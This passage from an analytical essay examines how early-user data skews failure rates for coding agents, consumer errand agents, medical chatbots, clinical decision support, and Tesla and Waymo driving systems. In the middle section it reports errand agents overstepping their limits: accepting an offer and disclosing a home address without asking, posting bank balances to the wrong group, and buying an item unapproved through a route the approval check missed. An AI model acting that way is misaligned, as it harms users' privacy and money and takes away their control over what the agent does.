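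Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Users kept 65% of the agent's code when vibe coding and 56% when they wrote some themselves, which could mean that the code was better or that they checked it less carefully. Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference in security problems. Even in vibe coding sessions, the most common kind of user (36.7%) corrected the agent meticulously while keeping a stable goal. The study compares existing sessions rather than assigning people to a way of working, so the types of software may also differ.

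These results also show how much the choice of weights matters. Across all the code, the rate was 0.13 problems per thousand lines, close to the rate for human-written code. If that figure is an average weighted by lines, vibe coding supplied at most about 6% of the lines, although it made up 41% of sessions. Anyone forecasting security problems from the growth in vibe coding sessions would need to know how many lines those sessions add.

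The share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44.3% in the April release of *SWE-chat* to 59.4% in the September release. Between the two releases, the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Better agents may explain the increase, but so may the different mix of projects, users and products.

### Agents outside programming

Agents have since reached many people who don't program. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) describes 1.2 million sessions from May with Cowork, an agent designed for office work. Business operations, such as compiling reports and reconciling spreadsheets, made up 33.4% of sessions, writing and other content 16.4%, and software development only 8.7%. This mix is very different from Claude Code's, and Anthropic gives no success or failure rate for the Cowork sessions. Applying the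 rates from Claude Code would assume that a novice can spot a mistake in a spreadsheet or a report as easily as they can tell that a program won't run.

Newer research has not yet filled the gap. In August, Anthropic described a pilot in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May, with METR's sample coming from Claude Code. This outside scrutiny is valuable, but Anthropic excluded API customers and business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviews can uncover problems that logs miss, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and the sample would not include companies that had given up on Claude.

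Agents for personal errands reached a wider public in autumn 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, and OpenAI followed with Dots. A Hindustan Times columnist's review, *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, reports that Muse has been downloaded more than five million times and that running such an agent earlier in the year took considerable technical skill. The evidence about failures among these users is anecdotal.

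*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto man, asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, told the buyer that Robb was there. Robb had given the agent "always allow" permission but had expected it to check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address. For another item, Muse apparently suggested that he would take $100 less than his minimum, an error Meta acknowledged.

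A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes several other mishaps. Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXAI, posted a startup founder's bank balances to his company's Slack after confusing chat groups with similar names. An agent from the startup Instinct bought a woman a bikini that she says she never approved. The agent normally sends an approval link before a card payment, but this purchase used store credit, so the safeguard didn't apply. The woman estimates that the agent works perfectly 90% of the time.

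These stories can't provide a failure rate, because journalists look for striking failures and nobody has counted the errands that went well or the mistakes that users never noticed. They show how the conditions that limited the harm from coding agents' mistakes can disappear. Robb could disconnect Muse from his accounts, but he couldn't undo the disclosure of his address to a stranger. He also gave broad permission at the outset, whereas heavy users of Claude Code tended to use auto-approval more as they gained experience.

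The people in these stories are also early adopters. Robb reviews consumer technology for a living, and two of the others run startups. A mother in Austin who was already an enthusiastic Claude user had Muse organise her son's birthday party, and it merged two guests with the same first name into one. She checked the list and corrected it, but a parent who trusted the list would not have found out until the party.

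## Medical advice from chatbots: clinicians and the public

Checking a diagnosis takes medical training. A clinician who consults a language model knows which symptoms to mention and has a fair chance of spotting a bad answer, while a patient may have neither advantage. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises members of the public on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that the tool's errors can reach patients without a clinician in between. Some errors are also much more harmful than others, since wrongly advising a patient to wait can delay life-saving treatment, whereas wrongly advising them to hurry mostly adds to the health service's workload.

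### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint 2025, *Nature Medicine* 2026), Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public and randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group without AI. According to the summary in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who had a model's help identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

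The models alone therefore failed in about 5% of cases, while people using them failed in at least 65%. A developer who tested the models by typing in complete scenarios would have expected less than a tenth of the failures that ordinary users had.

The models had the medical knowledge, but users often left out details that mattered, and the models did not ask for them. In many other conversations, the model mentioned the right condition, but the user's final decision did not reflect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names the right condition in 68% of conversations and users adopt it in half of those. Ignoring users who identify the condition unaided, users would be right 34% of the time. Asking better questions might raise the 68% to 90%, but users would still be right only 45% of the time unless the model also got better at explaining which of its suggestions to take seriously.

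Sivanathan and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing details with the example of a woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, which could mean bleeding around the brain. A doctor would ask how the pain began. They also describe a test in which Auger and Scott gave current models 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, the models reached the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the history was only 20% complete, just 13.8% of their answers acknowledged that it was too early to decide, up from 5.2% with the full history, and the answers did not consider a wider range of diagnoses. Patients who leave out details therefore get an answer that sounds about as confident as any other.

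Patients are also poorly placed to notice the resulting errors. In another test that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, 76.6% of models' errors in managing patients were omissions, such as not recommending a scan. Someone who has never heard of the scan won't notice that it wasn't recommended, so the failure stays invisible, like many of those in chat logs.

Clinical expertise does not remove all of these risks. Models are most likely to accept a false claim when it is written in authoritative clinical prose, which is how clinicians write. A model may therefore be more likely to base its answer on a wrong test result recorded by a doctor than on a patient's vague misunderstanding.

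### Clinical officers in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford experiment, to check clinicians' work. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the electronic record in the background as the officer fills it in, so the patient doesn't have to describe anything to the model and the officer doesn't have to think of a question. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

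*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda had randomly given about half of its officers access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had it. During the main study period, from March to mid-April 2025, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

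The physicians could judge care only from the officers' notes. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may reflect better documentation. They also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0), although Korom and colleagues found fewer treatment errors even among visits of similar length. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa just over 0.2). Eight days later, patients in the two groups reported no significant difference in how they felt. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, and employed several of the authors.

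Treatment errors fell by 13% when physicians rated the records and by 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that, because a language model was checking the notes, they may have improved partly in ways that language models rate highly. This is a reason to be cautious about the success rates for chat assistants and coding agents, since many of those rates come from a model's judgement alone.

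The study gives better evidence of learning by doing than the comparisons of long-standing and new chatbot users, because Penda assigned the tool at random. Among officers who had it, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. Among the others, whose alerts Penda recorded but did not display, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Officers with the tool apparently learned to avoid mistakes before it flagged them, or at least to write notes that did not trigger a red alert.

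### What a wider rollout might lack

Penda had spent years preparing for AI Consult. It had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Staff adapted the model's instructions to Kenyan guidelines and to the tests and drugs available at the clinics. They tested different thresholds for alerts because officers began to ignore the tool when it interrupted too often. Officers had used an earlier version, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits.

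Officers ignored many of the alerts in the first month. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and told them how they ranked against their peers on handling red alerts. It also persuaded officers to write their notes during the visit, since an alert is of little use once the patient has collected the medicine. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

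During the first month, before most of this work, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Coaching may not explain all of the later improvement, because Penda was still fixing slow responses and adjusting the alerts during that first month, and the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap. But a clinic that bought the software without the technical work or the coaching would have little reason to expect the 16% reduction.

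In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later randomised trial at Penda, which tested the tool without new incentives to use it. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

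After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably changed the direction of the result because the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics, so the raw comparison was partly between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

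Officers with the tool again kept better records, and expert reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. This is evidence that AI Consult has some effect without continual encouragement. But the trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, so many of the officers had probably just received the coaching. Their results may be a poor guide to how officers elsewhere would do with the software and a short training session.

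The trial also shows that trained users filter a model's advice imperfectly. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

Officers sometimes accept harmful advice as well. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar system in sixteen Kenyan clinics. According to Sivanathan and colleagues' summary, the system gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted them at least partly in 59% of those visits, or 4.6% of all visits. Follow-up found no resulting injuries to patients. Members of the public, who have no medical training, would presumably reject harmful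 advice less often.

### Wrong advice and experience with AI

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured how wrong advice affects clinicians and whether hiding it helps. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states nine cases each, based on real patients hospitalized with severe breathing problems. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. They worked on the first three cases alone and on the other six with help from a non-chatbot AI model that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100.

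The researchers randomly divided the clinicians into two groups. One group saw all of the model's scores, and the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. On the decisions the model got wrong, clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% in the group that saw the wrong scores and to 55% in the group that saw the message instead.

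Clinicians who saw wrong scores from the model gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones. When the researchers hid the scores, unnecessary treatment returned to its original level, but clinicians still missed 42% of necessary treatments, compared with 31% when they worked alone. Some may have taken a hidden score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this.

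The results differed between the 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool in their practice before and the 181 who had not:

| Percentage points of accuracy | New to such tools | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Lost when clinicians saw wrong advice | 12 | 9 |
| Regained when the researchers withheld it | 3 | 9 |
| Remaining loss | 9 | 0 |

Suppose that 30% of a hospital's first users are new to such tools, and that the share later rises to 90%. If the figures in the table hold, wrong advice at first lowers accuracy by 9.9 points, and withholding doubtful advice reduces the loss to 2.7 points. Later, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 11.7 points, and withholding doubtful advice reduces the loss to 8.1. The mix of users has little effect on the harm from unfiltered advice but a large effect on how much the safeguard helps. If the hospital ran a trial only among its first users, it would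 conclude that the safeguard removes almost three-quarters of the harm, but among later users it would remove less than a third.

The evidence for this forecast is weak. Jabbour and colleagues did not test the differences between subgroups for statistical significance because the study was too small. If the experienced clinicians were evenly split, each figure for them comes from about 40 people. The experienced clinicians were also more likely to be male, older and fully qualified doctors, so something other than experience with AI may have protected them.

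The pattern differs when the same clinicians are grouped by training. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time than doctors, lost 18 points when they saw wrong advice and regained 13 when the researchers withheld it. Doctors lost 10 and regained only 2. The group with less training was misled more but benefited more from the safeguard, whereas clinicians new to AI benefited less. A hospital would need to know whether its later users have less clinical training or less experience with AI, and it would need larger studies to know whether either pattern is real.

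The experiment's safeguard was also better than any a hospital could buy, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong score, along with a few correct ones. A real system has to estimate when its scores are wrong, and will sometimes confidently display a wrong one.

### Newer models

The Oxford experiment used models that are now old, but more medical knowledge can't close much of the gap it found. Working alone, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, so a perfect model would have gained only about 5 points. Most of the improvement would have to come from asking better questions and making sure users understand the answers.

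There is some evidence of progress in the questions chatbots ask. In SymptomAI, a 2026 study, Sivanathan and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 people to different kinds of conversation with a chatbot. Agents that carried out a systematic interview before suggesting a diagnosis did better than those that let the user lead, and their lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. Telling a model to ask more questions may not be enough, since earlier research found that this could reduce accuracy by up to 11.3%. SymptomAI's result also concerns the chatbot's list of diagnoses, but many users in the Oxford experiment went wrong after the right condition had come up.

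Clinicians don't get the full benefit of a capable model either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a second trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. Meta-analyses published in 2026 find that clinicians with a language model do better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. But the effects vary widely, and the underlying studies have a substantial risk of bias. The difference between clinicians and the public is therefore probably one of degree, with clinicians getting more of the model's benefit.

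### Scenarios and real patients

The participants in the Oxford experiment were reading about somebody else's symptoms rather than their own, so they had less reason to persist, and they could not answer questions that the scenario did not cover. Someone in pain may try harder and knows exactly how it feels. The form of a test can also affect the model's performance, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues about tests of consumer health chatbots.

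This objection has more force against the 34.5% figure than against the finding that the models did not help, because the control group also worked from scenarios and did at least as well. It would undermine that finding only if being ill improved people's use of a chatbot more than their judgement without one. Real consultations may also be harder. The scenarios contained enough information for a model to identify the condition almost every time, whereas a real patient has to work out which of many sensations are worth mentioning.

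Trials with real patients have not yet done much to settle the question, because researchers have started with lower-risk patients. In a 2026 study, Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE took the histories of 100 urgent-care patients. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, each had a single main complaint, all spoke English and used a computer, and a physician watched every conversation. Another study tested a system designed to handle primary care visits autonomously. Across 1,094 visits, its first choice of diagnosis agreed with the clinician's 96.3% of the time, but that figure covers only cases in which the system was sufficiently confident. In the cases that this filter removed, agreement was 87.0%, so disagreement was about three and a half times as common. The study also excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis from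 the start.

Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, argue that such studies cannot show whether a chatbot is safe for patients who have not yet seen a clinician. A review they cite found only nineteen randomised trials using real-world data among 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. Their criticism is fair, although excluding emergencies is a sensible way to begin testing an unproven system. Excluding them means that the early failure rate contains no information about the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous, and reweighting the other patients cannot supply it.

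## Driver assistance and robotaxis: adjusting crash rates for roads and drivers

Road crashes are easier to count than bad medical advice. A collision that injures someone or sets off an airbag rarely goes unnoticed, and the odometer records the distance driven, so developers can report crashes per mile without relying on a language model to judge the outcome. But a crash is usually less likely on a mile of motorway than on a mile of city-centre road. Early miles also tend to be driven in newer cars, many of which brake automatically in an emergency, by owners who differ from the average driver in age and in how closely they watch the system.

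Differences in roads alone can make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, and that a driver-assistance system has more crashes than they do on both:

| Crashes per million miles | Motorways | Other roads | Motorway share of miles | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.10 |
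| System, as owners use it | 1.2 | 5.0 | 90% | 1.58 |
| System, on human drivers' mix of roads | 1.2 | 5.0 | 30% | 3.86 |

The system appears to halve the crash rate because owners use it mostly on motorways. On the same mix of roads, it would crash about 25% more often than human drivers.

### Tesla's first city-street testers

Tesla sells driver-assistance systems that steer, brake and accelerate but require the driver to watch the road throughout. The basic system is Autopilot, and the more ambitious one, "Full Self-Driving", needs the same supervision despite its name. In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of early-access users a test version of Full Self-Driving that could steer on city streets, according to *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month* (Hetzner, 2021). A year later about 2,000 people had it, most of them Tesla employees or diehard owners (CarScoops,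 2021).

Tesla then began choosing new testers by how they drove. Owners who wanted access lost points for hard braking, following too closely, aggressive turns, collision warnings and being forced out of Autopilot. SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD Beta* (2021) explains that Tesla used these to predict how often each owner would have a collision, then converted the prediction into a score out of 100. In October 2021, Tesla gave access to about 1,000 owners with perfect scores over 100 miles, and planned to admit those with 99 next, then 98. Darryn John (2021) reported on the enthusiast site Drive Tesla Canada that Tesla had also announced it would remove owners who repeatedly misused the system. Tesla dropped the score requirement in November 2022.

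Selecting attentive drivers as early users was a sensible way to limit harm, since an unproven system needs close supervision, but it meant that the early miles contained little evidence about inattentive drivers. Removing people for misuse added survivorship bias, because the drivers most likely to crash would contribute few later miles.

Tesla's score may have selected owners for enthusiasm as much as for caution. Tesla had been scoring people for only about two weeks, and someone who badly wants a new feature can drive gently for 100 miles. InsideEVs described a video in which a driver could speed, run red lights and skip his turn signals without losing points.

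Tesla also released new software as it widened access. Version 10.2 went to owners with perfect scores, and John reported plans to add owners who scored 99 with version 10.3 and those who scored 98 with version 10.4. A change in the crash rate between versions could therefore have come from the software or from the drivers. Tesla's quarterly safety reports did not include crash rates by score, so outsiders could not separate the two effects.

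### Goodall's adjustment of Autopilot crash rates

Tesla published crash rates for Autopilot, and Goodall (2023) tried to make them comparable with ordinary driving in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. He used Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021, which counted a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deployed. Tesla gave one rate for cars on Autopilot and another for cars driven manually with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Over the eleven quarters, the Autopilot rate was on average 43% lower.

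To adjust for roads, Goodall needed to know where people used Autopilot and how risky those roads were. He estimated where they used it from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which he treated as freeways, accounted for 93% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of the miles people drove themselves. He estimated the risk from a national study that recorded about 3,500 volunteers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. It found 386 crashes serious enough to report to the police per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, a ratio of 2.01. Freeways made up 28% of all the miles in that study.

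In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its crash rate on other roads was also 2.01 times its freeway rate, then

> 0.93 × freeway rate + 0.07 × 2.01 × freeway rate = 23.9

which gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. Applying the national mix of roads then gives

> 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The same steps barely change the rate for cars with only active safety features, because their owners already drove on roughly the national mix of roads:

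| Crashes per 100 million miles, first quarter of 2021 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Active safety features only | 48.8 | 49.5 |
| Autopilot's advantage | 51% | 22% |

Across all eleven quarters, the crash rate with Autopilot averaged 43% lower than without it before adjustment and 10% lower after. In two quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot.

Goodall then adjusted for age. In a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners, 13% were under 40, compared with 38% of licensed US drivers. Drivers under 25 crash far more often than others, so adjusting the owners' ages to match the national ones raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. He used the same ages for both groups of Tesla miles, so the 10% figure did not change. The adjustment matters for comparing Teslas with the general public, but he did not make that comparison because Tesla's definition of a crash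 was too unclear.

The 10% figure is fragile because the ratio of 2.01 depends on which crashes are counted. Goodall thought that police-reportable crashes matched Tesla's definition best, but the national study found 668 of those per 100 million miles, compared with Tesla's figure of about 50. The study's rate for crashes with an airbag deployment was much closer, at 27. Airbag crashes were slightly more common on freeways than elsewhere (29 versus 26 per 100 million miles), so if Goodall had used them, Autopilot's advantage would have grown to about 47%. However, the airbag ratio comes from only about nine crashes, so it is hardly more reliable. Using the study's category of severe crashes gives an advantage of about 15%.

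The adjustment also relies heavily on extrapolation, because roads other than freeways make up 72% of the adjusted mix but only 7% of Autopilot's miles. If Autopilot handles junctions worse than human drivers do, the assumed ratio is too low. Even on freeways, drivers often turn Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to exit, which is riskier than staying in lane. Tesla counts crashes that happen within five seconds of Autopilot being switched off, but this only partly corrects for the problem.

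*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2023) found that in January 2023 Tesla had revised its past crash rates and merged all driving without Autopilot into one category. The Autopilot rates fell by only 3.6% on average, but the comparison rate for the first quarter of 2021 became 101.6, more than twice the 48.8 that Goodall had used. This increased Autopilot's unadjusted advantage from 51% to 79%. The merged rate was close to the old rate for cars with no active safety features on, even though emergency braking switches on by default every time the car starts. Goodall suspects that some data are missing.

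Official figures can have the same problem. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, claimed that the rate of Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% after the cars got Autosteer, part of Autopilot. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, a replication that used data released after a lawsuit, traced the result to faulty mileage figures.

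### Waymo's human benchmark

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has no human drivers whose selection could skew its crash rate, but the company and its riders largely determine where the cars go. Waymo therefore adjusts the human crash rate to match the miles its own cars drive, whereas Goodall adjusted Autopilot's crash rate to national conditions.

Waymo explains the method on its Safety Impact data hub. The company starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. In another invented example, human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and eight in the centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, so their average is 3.2. For a robotaxi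 fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre, the benchmark should be 6.2. A fleet with 3.1 injury crashes per million miles would look about as safe as human drivers if compared with the 3.2 average, but its crash rate is half the adjusted benchmark.

Waymo does not adjust its human crash benchmark for the time of day, because its mileage estimates for human drivers are annual averages. People crash more often late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, which seems likely for a taxi service, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

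The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault. The intervals come from the number of crashes these rates imply and treat the human benchmark as exact:

| | Million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
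| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74–95% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo vehicles had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the benchmark. These counts give an interval of roughly 85–99% for the reduction.

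The overall reduction depends heavily on San Francisco, which has 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be 73%. The overall reduction could therefore fall as Waymo expands into places that resemble Phoenix or Los Angeles, even if Waymo performs as well in every city as it does now.

Waymo's staff produced these figures. Their method has passed peer review, most recently in a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), that paper found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according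 to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, so the 68% reduction has an interval of roughly 60–76%.

The two analyses agree less on individual cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that IIHS found Waymo crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% less in Los Angeles and 35% less in San Francisco, but 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS counted minor crashes as well as those causing injuries and covered an earlier period, which may explain much of the difference.

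### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxi companies have had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. Waymo corrects for this by raising its human benchmark for injury crashes. Without the correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, with no correction. IIHS instead removed crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, which left 22% of the 736 it reviewed. It could calculate a useful crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had volunteered its mileage.

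The average human driver isn't a demanding standard either. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that average crash rates include drunk and distracted driving, so a vehicle that only matches them does worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That benchmark is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but less helpful to a careful driver deciding whether to take one.

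Critics cited by Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing Waymo's new, sensor-laden cars with an ageing fleet of human-driven cars mainly shows the value of automatic braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. For property damage, the reductions were 88% and 86%. By these figures, the newest human-driven cars had perhaps 15–20% fewer claims than average, so newer technology explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

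Waymo also pools all its miles, although its software keeps changing. If the injury crash rate had doubled after March 2026, when the total stood at about 220 million miles, the pooled rate in June would have been only 19% higher. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse and that recent miles already dominate the total. Earlier totals allow a rough check for Phoenix. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) gives 0.58 injury crashes per million miles over 68.6 million miles up to December 2025. Subtracting those crashes and miles from the June totals leaves about 12 crashes in the next 23.5 million miles, or 0.5 per million, so the rate in Phoenix, at least, doesn't seem to have risen.

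### New cities, freeways and school buses

Waymo's benchmark describes the roads where its cars already drive, so safety in new cities has to be tested separately. Crash results from new cities are good. Waymo left Atlanta out of its analysis of data up to December 2025 because it had too few miles there. Three months later, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quoted the company's claim of 86% fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles in the city. But published crash data still lag behind the expansion. In October 2026 Waymo (2026) opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, none of which appears in the crash analysis.

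Most of the problems that emerged involved situations that were rare or absent in the earlier miles. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed and drove in. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company recalled 3,791 vehicles over the fault and kept its cars off more of the roads likely to flood. In May, it suspended service in Atlanta after further flooding. It also had to pause operations in Texas and Tennessee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

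A road can have few crashes per mile for human drivers and still contain situations that software handles badly. Goodall's data would suggest that freeways are the easier roads, but in May Waymo stopped all the freeway rides it had begun offering in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes the recall that followed in June, after 13 cases in Phoenix and the Bay Area in which cars had driven past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo later resumed the service but paused it again in November over construction zones and emergency vehicles, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.*

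None of this would have shown up in Waymo's crash rates. The rates exclude freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a comparison, and driving into a construction zone without hitting anything is not a crash. NHTSA's data for Phoenix contained no incidents related to freeway construction when the service stopped. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that aggregate safety dashboards can obscure such unusual cases. These cases can still occur alongside a large reduction in injuries, and a city may reasonably care more about the injuries.

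A rare failure is hard to judge without knowing how often cars were in a situation where it could occur. For example, US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In Austin, Waymo's cars failed to do so at least 19 times between the start of the 2025–26 school year and January, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Waymo had been carrying passengers in Phoenix since 2020, so its cars had presumably encountered school buses before. Austin's school district counts more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, which suggests that it monitors its buses closely and may have noticed a failure that went unrecorded elsewhere.

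Waymo said in January that none of these incidents had involved a collision, that its cars safely passed through thousands of school bus encounters every week, and that they did better than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company citing the district's 10,000 violations. That count doesn't show that Waymo's cars do better, because human drivers also cover far more miles in Austin. A useful comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met.

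Human supervision did not always help. In January, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly said they were not, and the car drove on. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's.

Waymo had finished updating its software by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had stopped them from running school bus stop signs. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted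 Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Neither statement gives a failure rate. The fleet's mileage grew quickly after the update, so the number of incidents could have risen even if the rate per school bus encountered fell. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

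## Spironolactone: a heart drug outside its trial

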